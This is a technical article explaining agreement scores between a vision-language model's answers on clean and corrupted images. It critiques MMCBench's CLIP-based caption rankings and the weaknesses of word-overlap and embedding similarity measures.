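# Agreement between a model's answers on clean and corrupted images as a robustness score

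## The score and why it needs no correct answer

A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a question, and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, read scanned documents, interpret medical images and guide robots. The images these models receive in practice are often worse than the ones in test sets, because cameras shake, fog obscures the scene or software compresses the picture. An agreement score is one way to measure how well a model handles such images. A tester gives the model the same prompt twice, once with the clean image and once with a damaged copy, and records how similar the two answers are. The score is the average of these similarities over many images and many kinds of damage. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers to compute it, which is the main reason people use the score and the source of most doubts about it.

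### Corruptions and severity levels

A corruption is image damage that nobody designed to fool the model, unlike an adversarial perturbation, where an attacker searches for the small change that does the most harm to one particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard catalogue of corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built a test set, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection for object recognition. Most of the types imitate physical conditions, such as poor light (Gaussian noise), a moving camera (motion blur) or ice on the lens (frost). Each type comes at five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

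A severity level is a setting of a corruption's parameters, such as the width of a blur or the variance of the noise. The levels are ranks within one corruption and do not form a common scale. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared two implementations of "Gaussian blur", each with levels 1 to 5, and found that the same level differed between them both visually and in measured distortion. Human impressions of severity are also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions about images. Darkening the images at high severity lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while glass blur at low severity, which imitates the view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1.

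Benchmarks also differ in how severe their strongest corruptions are. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 corruption types and, where a parameter has no natural maximum, sets the top level at the strongest damage that still leaves the image recognizable to people. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) goes further, and its top level can mislead a human viewer about, for example, how many people are in the picture. This difference matters more for an agreement score than for accuracy, because an agreement score treats every changed answer as a fault, which is much less reasonable when a person can no longer see what the picture shows.

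### Scoring against a reference answer

The usual measure of robustness is reference-based. It needs a reference answer, meaning a correct answer that people or a dataset supply. The share of correct answers on clean images is the clean accuracy, and the share on damaged images is the corrupted accuracy. Some benchmarks report corrupted accuracy alone. Others relate it to clean accuracy, as *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions about images, does with the formula

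$$\text{degradation} = 1 - \frac{\text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

A model's accuracy and its relative robustness can differ widely. On a reduced version of their benchmark, Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 78.7% on clean images to 71.9% on corrupted ones for Qwen2.5-VL, and from 70.5% to 62.2% for GPT-4o. By the formula above, Qwen2.5-VL lost about 9% of its accuracy and GPT-4o about 12%. MiniGPT-4, an older and much weaker model, went from 27.7% to 28.3%. Relative to its clean accuracy, it was the most robust of the eleven models tested, because it answered little more than a quarter of the questions correctly to begin with and so had little accuracy to lose. Relative scores can therefore make a weak model look good even when the tester has reference answers, but the tester can then also see that the model's clean accuracy is low.

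Reference answers take a lot of work. Li and colleagues assembled 1,485 question-answer pairs for *R-Bench*. Human experts tried the questions from existing datasets, and the team re-annotated the image whenever the experts could not answer correctly. The team also wrote new questions and answers for all the images it had collected. Captions take even more work, because a grader has to check a text of around 40 words against each point in the reference.

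### The agreement score

The agreement score replaces the reference answer with the model's own answer to the clean image:

$$A(f)=\frac{1}{|X|\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in X}\ \sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}} s\big(f(x,q),\,f(T(x),q)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $q$ is the fixed prompt, $X$ is the set of clean images, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of corruptions, each at a set severity. $T(x)$ is a corrupted copy of image $x$, so $f(x,q)$ is the clean answer and $f(T(x),q)$ is the corrupted answer. The comparison function $s$ turns the two answers into a number, usually 1 when they are the same and less when they differ. It may compare their words or their embeddings (vectors that a trained encoder assigns to texts), or it may use another language model's verdict. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the score is reference-free.

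*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) derives the simplest case, for models that choose from a fixed list of labels. It starts from the error rate on corrupted images, the average of $[f(T(x)) \neq y]$, where $y$ is the correct label and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. When the correct labels are unknown, it replaces $y$ with $f(x)$, the model's prediction on the clean image. This gives the label flip probability, the share of answers on corrupted images that differ from the answer on the clean image. If $s$ is exact match, the agreement score is one minus this share.

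Using the clean answer in place of the correct label does not change the score on any image where the clean answer is correct. With exact match and one correct label per image, agreement and corrupted accuracy can therefore differ by at most the share of clean answers that are wrong. This limit is 5 percentage points for a model with 95% clean accuracy and 50 points for a model with 50% clean accuracy. Agreement therefore approximates corrupted accuracy well when clean accuracy is high, but a tester without labels does not know whether it is high.

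For example, one of the other images might be a photograph of three dogs. The model describes the clean photograph once and damaged versions of it three times.

| Image | Answer | Same words as the clean answer | Same meaning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | two dogs | | | no |
| Blurred | two dogs | yes | yes | no |
| Noisy | a pair of dogs | no | yes | no |
| Fogged | three dogs | no | no | yes |

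The agreement is 1/3 by exact match and 2/3 by meaning. The only answer that lowers the score by meaning is the correct one. If the model had repeated its wrong answer of two dogs for the foggy image, its score by meaning would have been 1.

Li and colleagues distinguish three measures for such a case. Absolute robustness is the correctness of the answers on corrupted images, here 1/3. Relative robustness is the correctness of the clean answer multiplied by the agreement, here 0 because the clean answer was wrong. They call agreement alone "similarity" and do not accept it as a measure of robustness.

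Altering an image apparently corrects a model's wrong answers fairly often, at least when the change is mild. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifting the image turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. For rotation, the counts were 390 and 262. Shifts and rotations are not blur or fog, and the proportions may well differ for heavier damage. But in this test, about 40 to 47% of the flips that changed an answer's correctness were improvements, and each of them would have lowered an agreement score.

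### Why people use it anyway

The score's most obvious advantage is that it needs no labels. Koddenbrock and colleagues say they measure answer flips because labels are scarce and expensive, and their test cases include medical scans, factory inspection and satellite images. Labeling images correctly in fields like these often takes a specialist.

A second reason to score without a correct answer is that one photograph can have many good free-form captions. Scoring against a reference caption that leaves out the grass unfairly penalizes a model that mentions it, but two captions by the same model, written to the same prompt, tend to resemble each other in style and length. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) could therefore compare dozens of captioning models without collecting reference captions for the test images.

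The score can also be computed on images that outsiders may not see, or that are too recent to have been labeled. A hospital could compute it on its own scans without sending them to annotators. The operator of a camera system could corrupt this morning's frames and compare the model's answers on the clean and corrupted versions, which takes one additional run of the model per corruption. The score would then reflect the images the model processes in use, which may be nothing like those in a public benchmark.

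A test that compares only a model's own outputs can still require correct answers when its images are chosen. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tests models for robots that collect trash under water, a setting where labelled images are scarce. Its test compares a model's outputs before and after a small change to the image. But the study used 30 images that one of the models, BLIP, had already classified correctly, because it aimed to find errors caused by the change rather than existing ones. Choosing those images required knowing the correct answers, and it ensured that BLIP could not pass the test by repeating a wrong answer.

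### Where the idea comes from

The comparison of a model's outputs with each other has two ancestors, one in computer vision and one in software engineering.

The paper that introduced ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, defines corruption robustness as the probability that $f(c(x)) = y$, where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $c$ is a corruption. It also defines perturbation robustness, which doesn't use the label, as the probability that $f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small change. To measure perturbation robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences, each with more than 30 frames, in which a photograph changes a little at a time, for example by sliding one pixel to the left. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier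 of the time, it was 15.6% on sequences that slowly rescale the picture. In the noise sequences, each noisy frame is compared with the clean one, so the flip probability is exactly one minus an exact-match agreement score.

ImageNet-P changes images so little that it is hard to argue the correct class has changed. Agreement scores apply the same formula to corruptions as strong as those in ImageNet-C, where that is open to argument. Even with tiny changes, the predictions of VGG networks could be as stable as those of ResNets or more so, although VGG networks were worse at classifying corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the measures of stability and of accuracy on corrupted images "track distinct concepts".

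The score also derives from metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose output is hard to check. For example, it may be impractical to check that a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way roads. But swapping the start and the destination must leave the distance unchanged, and if it does not, the program has a bug. Chen and colleagues also recommended the method for software already in use, because people do not normally check its output. Researchers later applied the method to machine learning. *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* (2022) used it on six captioning systems and reported 16,825 suspected errors, of which between 84.9% and 98.4% were genuine, depending on the test. In the underwater tests of Yousaf and colleagues, the relation is $y = y'$, meaning that the output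 for the changed image should equal the output for the original.

A metamorphic test can reveal errors but cannot show that a program is free of them. If two outputs differ when they should be equal, at least one is wrong, though the test does not show which. If they are equal, they may still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues advise the tester to go on assuming that the program has errors. An agreement score uses the same comparison but treats the share of matching outputs as a measure of quality. With the three dogs, the disagreement in the fog did expose an error, but it was in the clean answer, and the score treated the corrupted answer as the wrong one.

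### Three readings of a high score

A reader may take a model's agreement score of 0.9 as a measure of whether its output is stable, whether it is still right, or whether it depends on the image.

The formula measures stability, but only as well as the comparison function recognizes when two answers are the same. How much a high score implies about correctness depends on how often the clean answers were right. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the image, since a model that ignores the picture and guesses from the wording of the question will give the same answer however badly the image is corrupted. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) Examine this problem for medical images in *Consistent but Dangerous*. They varied the wording of the question and left the picture undamaged, but their way of sorting answers also applies to corrupted images. They sorted answers by whether they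 stay the same under the variation and whether they change once the image is removed. They label answers that stay the same in both cases "Dangerous", and a test of consistency alone would pass them all.

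## How MMCBench computes agreement for image captions

Zhang and colleagues built MMCBench to compare captioning models without reference captions. It also covers making images from text, speech from text and text from speech. Its captioning part ranks 38 models by two scores. The output-only score compares the clean caption with the corrupted caption, so it is an agreement score as defined by the formula above. The image-to-caption score compares the corrupted caption with the clean image. The two scores put the models in quite different orders, and the model that comes first on one is 21st on the other.

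### Choosing the images

Zhang and colleagues took 3 million images from LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection of attractive pictures from the web, and looked for 1,000 that would be hard for captioning models. Three small captioners, ViT-GPT2, BLIP Base and GIT Base, described the images clean and under the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity level 3. An image's inconsistency score was one minus the average cosine similarity between its clean and corrupted captions. The 1,000 images with the highest scores became the "hard" set, and another 1,000 drawn at random became the "random" set.

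The selection therefore already uses an agreement score, computed on other models. It worked in the sense that all 38 models have lower output-only scores on the hard images than on the random ones, at both strengths of corruption. (The paper's appendix states the opposite, that models do "considerably better" on the hard images, but this must be a slip, because the table next to it shows the reverse in every row.)

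But the hard images lower some models' scores more than others'. BLIP Base, ViT-GPT2 and GIT Base, which were used to select the hard images, are also among the 38 ranked models and have the three largest drops in average similarity from random to hard images. BLIP Base, for example, drops from 0.70 to 0.45, while InstructBLIP with the language model Vicuna 13B drops only from 0.80 to 0.74. The next largest drops belong to GIT Large and BLIP Large, the larger versions of two of the selecting models. This is what one would expect if the selection picked out images that are hard for these particular models, along with images that are hard in general.

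The hard images make up half of each model's final score, so how they were selected affects the results. InstructBLIP with Vicuna 13B has the highest output-only score overall, but on the random images alone it would be fourth and LLaVA-v1.5, also with Vicuna 13B, would be first. Zhang and colleagues report that models containing a large language model consistently outperform those without one, and they attribute the added resilience to the language model. But none of the three captioners used to select the hard images contains a large language model, so the hard set is biased against models without one. On the random images, BLIP Large, which has no large language model, scores higher than CogVLM and all three versions of MiniGPT-4, which have one. "Consistently" is therefore too strong, although the general pattern holds on the random images, where the 20 highest scores all belong to models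 with a large language model.

### Corruptions, prompt and decoding

MMCBench applies 29 corruptions to each image. Most are the noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions from ImageNet-C. Others rotate the image, cut pieces out, shuffle it like a jigsaw puzzle or reduce it to a drawing of its edges, which a camera or a bad connection would rarely do. The paper's list names only 28 corruptions. The missing one is probably the elastic transform, which stretches parts of the image, because it is one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions and is not listed.

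Each corruption has a heavy and a light version. Two sets of images and two strengths make four settings, and a model's final score is the unweighted average of its scores on the four. Each model's score is based on 116,000 comparisons (4 settings × 29 corruptions × 1,000 images), but only 2,000 different photographs. The corrupted images are public, so anyone can run a newer model on them. The *MMCBench* dataset, posted by the user javyduck on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, has one captioning file for each setting, about 24 gigabytes in all.

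MMCBench gives every model that takes instructions the same prompt, "Describe this image as detailed as possible." The prompt affects the output-only score because a detailed caption contains more statements that can change than a short one does. Models like BLIP and GIT, which produce captions without instructions, write much shorter texts, so the benchmark compares models on slightly different tasks.

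Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding "wherever feasible". In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the same image always gets the same caption. If a model samples tokens at random instead, two captions of the same clean image will differ, and the output-only score will count this difference as an effect of the corruption. Zhang and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what the models can do, since greedy decoding may not produce a model's best output. This is reasonable for caption quality, but greedy decoding probably raises the agreement score because it removes random variation.

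The paper counts 58 checkpoints for captioning (versions of models with different weights, for example from training on different data). Where a model had several checkpoints, the ranking shows the best one. This gave those models more chances at a high score, though the effect is probably small compared with the differences discussed below.

### Two scores from one CLIP model

Both scores use the same version of CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for texts. Its training pulls the embedding of an image towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Write $v$ for the image encoder, $t$ for the text encoder and $f(x)$ for the caption that the model under test gives to image $x$, leaving out the fixed prompt. In each setting, the output-only score is

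$$S_{\text{out}} = 100\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(t(f(x)),\,t(f(T(x)))\big)$$

and the image-to-caption score is

$$S_{\text{img}} = 100\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(v(x),\,t(f(T(x)))\big).$$

The sums over $T$ run over the 29 corruptions, and a cosine is at most 1, so each score has a maximum of 2,900. Dividing by 2,900 gives the average cosine per pair, which is easier to read. The highest output-only score, 2,224.5 for InstructBLIP with Vicuna 13B, becomes about 0.77. The lowest, 1,258.5 for MiniGPT v2, becomes about 0.43. (Zhang and colleagues attribute that model's low scores to its tendency not to caption corrupted images at all.)

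The image-to-caption scores are far lower. CogVLM has the highest, 857.25, or about 0.30 per pair. CLIP usually gives low cosines to an image and a text even when the text fits the image well, so a low score doesn't mean the captions are bad, and no model can get near 2,900. Two identical captions have a cosine of exactly 1, so a 0.30 on this score can't be compared with a 0.77 on the other. Only the order of the models can be compared. Both scores also miss whatever CLIP misses, such as a wrong number of objects in an otherwise similar caption.

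Zhang and colleagues prefer the image-to-caption score, which they call cross-modality consistency, and report it in the main part of the paper. MMCBench's main ranking of captioning models is therefore not based on agreement between a model's answers. The output-only results, which measure that agreement, are in the appendix. For speech, Zhang and colleagues had to rely on output-only scores because the available encoder for audio and text had learned mainly from sound classification and did not seem to reflect how well the models performed.

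### CogVLM is first on one score and 21st on the other

The table gives both scores for some of the 38 models, with ranks in brackets.

| Model (language model) | Image-to-caption | Output-only |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM (Vicuna 7B) | 857.25 (1) | 1,992.00 (21) |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) | 815.75 (2) | 2,204.50 (3) |
| ShareGPT4V (Vicuna 7B) | 804.50 (3) | 2,009.25 (20) |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 13B) | 796.25 (5) | 2,224.50 (1) |
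| LLaVA-v1.5 (Vicuna 13B) | 794.50 (7) | 2,206.75 (2) |
| InstructBLIP (Flan T5 XL) | 751.00 (20) | 2,182.50 (4) |
| ViT-GPT2 (GPT2) | 452.50 (37) | 1,704.25 (29) |
| MiniGPT v2 (LLaMA2 7B) | 441.75 (38) | 1,258.50 (38) |

Across all 38 models, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the 20 models with the highest image-to-caption scores, it is only about 0.33. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations usually weaken over a narrower range of models. Still, a person choosing among good captioners could infer little about one score from the other.

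CogVLM falls so far because its captions change a good deal even when the corruption is slight. On random images with light corruption, the average similarity between its captions for clean and corrupted images is 0.73, compared with 0.84 for BLIP2 with Flan T5 XL, the highest in that setting. Yet in all four settings, CogVLM's captions for corrupted images match the clean images better than any other model's, as measured by CLIP. The simplest explanation is that CogVLM often describes a corrupted image differently but about as well. It might mention the bench in one caption and the trees behind it in the other, which lowers the output-only score.

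Caption length may partly explain these shifts in rank. ShareGPT4V, whose developers trained it on detailed captions, falls 17 places, and MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 13B falls 13, while InstructBLIP with Flan T5 XL rises 16. A caption that names only the main subject has few details that can change. But this is a guess, and random variation in decoding could produce the same pattern if some of these models did not use greedy decoding. Running each model twice on the same clean image would distinguish the two explanations by showing how much its captions vary without corruption.

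Whether the larger version of InstructBLIP is more consistent depends on the score used. The version with Vicuna 13B is ahead on the output-only score, but the version with Vicuna 7B is ahead on the image-to-caption score, which fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that a larger language model does not necessarily give higher consistency.

### Lafite and the authors' own warning

In the text-to-image task, the model draws a picture from a caption, and the corruption is applied to the caption. Zhang and colleagues used 23 text corruptions, such as typing errors, swapped words and paraphrases, so the maximum score is 2,300, or 100 per corruption. The output-only score compares the picture drawn from the clean caption with the picture drawn from the corrupted one. The cross-modality score compares the clean caption itself with the picture drawn from the corrupted one.

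Lafite, an older image generator, ranks first of 27 models on the output-only score, with 1,737.25, or 0.76 per pair. The largest version of IF, a much better generator, is second with 0.69 per pair. On the cross-modality score, IF is first and Lafite is 26th, with 481.75. Lafite's pictures hardly change when the caption is damaged, but they didn't match the caption well even before the damage.

Zhang and colleagues warn in the introduction that a model which always writes poor captions may get a high output-only score, which is why they report both scores. In the appendix they give Lafite as the example, but they do not explain why it is so stable. Its pictures may look alike whatever the caption. Comparing its pictures for unrelated captions would test this, but the benchmark's tables do not include such a chance level.

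Lafite is the extreme case, but other models also rank very differently on the two scores. Stable Diffusion v2 is fifth on the cross-modality score and 22nd on output-only, and the image generator Karlo is ninth on cross-modality and last on output-only. A similar case in captioning is not visible in the overall ranking, because that ranking includes the hard images that ViT-GPT2 helped to choose. On the random images, ViT-GPT2 has an output-only average of 0.705, slightly above CogVLM's 0.699. On the same images, its image-to-caption average is 0.18, the third lowest of all 38 models, while CogVLM's is 0.30, the highest. Judged only by their agreement scores on these images, the two models would seem about equally robust, even though ViT-GPT2 writes far worse captions.

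### The image-to-caption score has no clean baseline

The image-to-caption score avoids this particular mistake, since a caption that does not fit the image gets a low cosine however stable it is. But it has a different problem, which is that it doesn't measure change. For a single image, it is equal to

$$\underbrace{\cos\big(v(x),t(f(x))\big)}_{\text{fit of the clean caption}}-\underbrace{\Big[\cos\big(v(x),t(f(x))\big)-\cos\big(v(x),t(f(T(x)))\big)\Big]}_{\text{loss from the corruption}}.$$

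MMCBench reports only the total, not its two parts. Suppose one model's captions have a cosine of 0.31 with clean images and 0.28 after corruption, while another model's captions have 0.26 both times. The first model gets the higher score even though only its cosine fell. Like accuracy on corrupted images, the score mixes how good a model is with how much it loses under corruption.

The published scores allow a rough check. Subtracting a model's score under heavy corruption from its score under light corruption removes most of the effect of caption quality and leaves the additional loss from the heavier corruption. The results for six of the models on the random images are as follows.

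| Model (language model) | Light | Heavy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM (Vicuna 7B) | 886 | 841 | 45 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (Qwen 7B) | 844 | 738 | 106 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 13B) | 835 | 790 | 45 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 (Vicuna 13B) | 827 | 788 | 39 |
| ViT-GPT2 (GPT2) | 551 | 503 | 48 |
| OpenFlamingo (MPT 7B) | 505 | 477 | 28 |

CogVLM loses as much as MiniGPT-4 and slightly more than LLaVA-v1.5, so its lead on these images comes almost entirely from writing captions that CLIP scores higher. On the hard images it looks more robust than its closest competitors, losing 72 points while InstructBLIP with Vicuna 7B loses 96 and ShareGPT4V loses 119. The average can hide how much a model's rank changes with the level of corruption. On the random images, Qwen-VL-Chat ranks fourth under light corruption and 21st under heavy corruption.

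Ranking models by the loss alone would be a mistake. OpenFlamingo with MPT 7B has one of the smallest losses, but according to Zhang and colleagues it did badly because its language model had no training in following instructions and sometimes ignored the request for a description. Off-topic text already fits poorly, so corruption can't reduce the fit much. MiniGPT-4's accuracy was similarly low to begin with in the multiple-choice test described earlier. The light versions are also not clean images, so the true loss is probably larger than the table shows, and may be much larger for some models.

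The missing baseline also affects the comparison of hard and random images. Zhang and colleagues write that image-to-caption scores are significantly lower on the hard images at the same strength of corruption. This is true under heavy corruption, but under light corruption eight of the 38 models, including CogVLM and all four versions of InstructBLIP, score slightly higher on the hard images. This is probably because CLIP gives higher cosine similarities to good captions of those images, but we can't tell without scores for the clean captions.

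Those scores would have taken very little extra computation. The clean captions already exist because the output-only score uses them, and comparing each with its own image adds 2,000 cosines per model to the 116,000 already computed. With these scores, a reader could see the quality of the clean captions separately from the loss caused by corruption, although CLIP would still be the only measure of both.

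### Later benchmarks

The models in MMCBench date from 2023 or before, so its rankings are of little use for judging the models people use now. Zhang and colleagues intended to keep adding new ones, but the front page of their code repository, sail-sg's *MMCBench*, lists no newer models or results. Other corruption benchmarks include newer models. For instance, Saxena and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families under 133 settings of image damage, and *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers 13 models and 19 corruptions at five severity levels.

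MMCBench's scoring method has not become standard in this later work. Li and colleagues reject it, but their overview of seven earlier benchmarks, including tests with adversarial attacks, helps to explain where it came from. Four of the seven compare a model's outputs before and after the image changes, and all four test only captioning. The benchmarks with multiple-choice questions score correctness instead, which is easy when the right option is known.

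*Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (2025) still tests captioning under controlled image damage, scoring captions with both older word-based measures and embedding-based ones. *MM-R³* (2024) treats consistency as worth measuring for its own sake. It examines whether models give equivalent answers when the input changes in ways that go beyond pixel noise, and it explicitly separates consistency from correctness and robustness. On that view, a poor model can score high without the measure being flawed, as long as nobody interprets the score as robustness.

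Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dysca*, use a different method to avoid labeling images by hand. They note that MMCBench did not examine how corruption affects different perceptual tasks, such as recognizing animals, reading text or judging a person's age. Their benchmark covers 20 such tasks. A program combines an object, an attribute, a background and a style into a prompt, such as a white kettle on a lawn in the style of a phone photograph, and an image generator draws the picture. Because the prompt specifies what the picture should show, the program can write a question and its correct answer by rule. Automatic filters remove pictures that did not come out as intended. This produced about 156,000 questions on corrupted images.

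The method provides correct answers without human annotators, which removes one of the main reasons for using an agreement score in public benchmarks. But it works only for synthetic pictures, so a hospital could not use it to test a model on its own scans. Its answers are also only as reliable as the generator and the filters.

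## Comparing two answers by shared words or by embeddings

MMCBench compares captions only by the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. There are many other comparison functions, and which changes lower a model's score depends on the choice of function. For one-word answers, checking whether the two are the same is often enough. For captions, a good function would give a high value when the corrupted image's caption has different wording but the same meaning, and a low value when one important word has changed. Measures based on shared words tend to do the opposite, and those based on embeddings often do too.

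### Measures of shared words

The strictest measure is normalized exact match. The tester converts both answers to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and scores the pair 1 if the results are identical and 0 otherwise. "Two dogs." and "two dogs" therefore match.

Token F1 gives partial credit. Let $a$ be the clean answer and $b$ the corrupted answer after normalization, $|a|$ and $|b|$ their lengths in words, and $m$ the number of words they share. Then

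$$F_1=\frac{2m}{|a|+|b|}.$$

Word order makes no difference to token F1, so "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" get a perfect score. ROUGE-L takes order into account by replacing $m$ with the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}.$$

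BLEU is stricter about order and counts runs of one to four consecutive words. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the corrupted answer that also occur in the clean answer, then

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\!\big(1,\,e^{1-|a|/|b|}\big)\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The first factor lowers the score of a corrupted answer that is shorter than the clean one. An answer of fewer than four words has no four-word runs, so BLEU in this form is useless for short answers.

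These measures normally compare a model's text with texts written by people. *VisMoDAI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, used BLEU, ROUGE-L and three related measures to compare BLIP-2's captions under 16 corruptions with human captions. Caption datasets often supply several human captions per image, which gives a reworded caption a better chance of resembling one of them. In an agreement score, the clean answer is the only text to compare with, so these measures penalize rewording more.

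### Embedding measures

A sentence encoder turns a whole answer into one vector, and the tester compares two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Developers train such encoders on pairs of related texts, so that "a man" and "a guy" get similar vectors even though they share no content word. This is their main advantage over counting shared words.

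CLIP's text encoder, which MMCBench uses, was trained to match captions with images rather than with other captions. It also accepts at most 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker, or roughly 50 to 60 English words. Software usually cuts off the rest, so two long captions that differ only after that point have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. This is a concern for MMCBench, which prompts models for as much detail as possible.

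*BERTScore* keeps one vector per token instead of one per answer. It matches each token of one answer with the most similar token of the other and averages these similarities. Doing this in both directions gives a precision and a recall, which it combines into an F1. Because the vectors depend on context, even unrelated sentences get fairly high values. *BERTScore* (2019) therefore estimates a baseline $b$, the average score of a million pairs of random sentences from the web, and rescales each score $R$ to

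$$\hat R=\frac{R-b}{1-b}.$$

With a baseline of 0.85, a raw score of 0.94 becomes 0.60. The rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change the order of the models.

### Five changes to one caption

The table compares the clean answer "A man is standing to the left of two parked buses" with five possible answers for the corrupted image. The word-based scores are calculated with the formulas above, after removing articles. The cosines are made up for illustration, but are in line with the measurements described below.

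| Change | Corrupted answer | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Cosine (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Two buses are parked, and on their left stands a man. | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Added detail | A man in a blue jacket is standing to the left of two parked buses on a wet street. | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Number | A man is standing to the left of three parked buses. | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
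| Left for right | A man is standing to the right of two parked buses. | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Negation | A man is not standing to the left of two parked buses. | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

All five answers score 0 on exact match. On the other measures, the paraphrase and the added detail score lowest, though both are harmless as long as the detail is true. The three answers that contradict the clean one score higher, and the negation scores highest on the word-based measures. This happens because a contradiction usually differs from the clean answer by only one or two words, while a paraphrase replaces or moves most of the words.

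The error in token F1 depends on the length of the answer. In a 40-word caption, changing one word lowers the score only to about 0.98, whether the word is "two" or "nearby".

### Negation, numbers and positions

Encoders often make the mistake in the table. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Across nine embedding models, cosine similarity to the headline was 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. Eight models placed the negation closer to the headline, and the ninth had a tie.

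Beyond this single example, Cao tested many sentence pairs from a benchmark in which people had rated how similar the sentences were. When people considered two sentences nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer to the original sentence than the negation was in 77% of cases. When they considered them roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time. So negating a sentence does change its embedding, but only about as much as a moderate change in content does.

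*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) helps explain this for models with separate image and text encoders. Adding "not" to a concept moved its text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of the vector's length. If the original and negated vectors have equal length, their cosine similarity is still $1-0.31^2/2$, or about 0.95, so it barely reflects the negation even though the embedding encodes it.

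*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested software that uses a cosine similarity threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. One such check, with a cut-off at 0.60, missed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. Changing "withhold" to "administer" in an instruction about a study drug left the cosine at 0.96. Moving the cut-off would not have helped much, because the rewrites that broke the meaning had cosines from 0.83 to nearly 1, and the faithful ones from 0.87 to 0.99.

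When faithful and reversed sentences shared equally many words with the original, the two best of Frias's nine encoder configurations gave the faithful sentence the higher cosine similarity in about 79 to 90% of comparisons, so Frias doesn't conclude that embeddings ignore meaning. But real reversals and paraphrases do not share equally many words with the original. The test sets were small and consisted of hypotheses and constraints, but captions probably behave similarly, particularly under light corruption, which may change only a few words.

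Other changes may be harder to detect than negation. In Frias's test, the check did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "should" for "must". In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) changed one thing at a time in English sentences and tested whether an encoder still placed the original closer to its translation than the changed version. Explicit negation was the easiest change to detect. Opposites, more general words ("bird" for "penguin") and swapped roles (who did what to whom) were harder. These harder changes matter for ordinary captions, which contain few negations but many objects, numbers and positions. Negation matters more in medical answers, where "no fracture" is a common and important statement.

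*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For single-digit whole numbers, the kind most common in captions, the average was 56% and the best model reached 62.5%. This task is harder than the one in an agreement score, because the embeddings must reflect that 20 is more than 15, while an agreement score only requires that 20 and 15 get different vectors. Frias's result on quantities is therefore more direct evidence.

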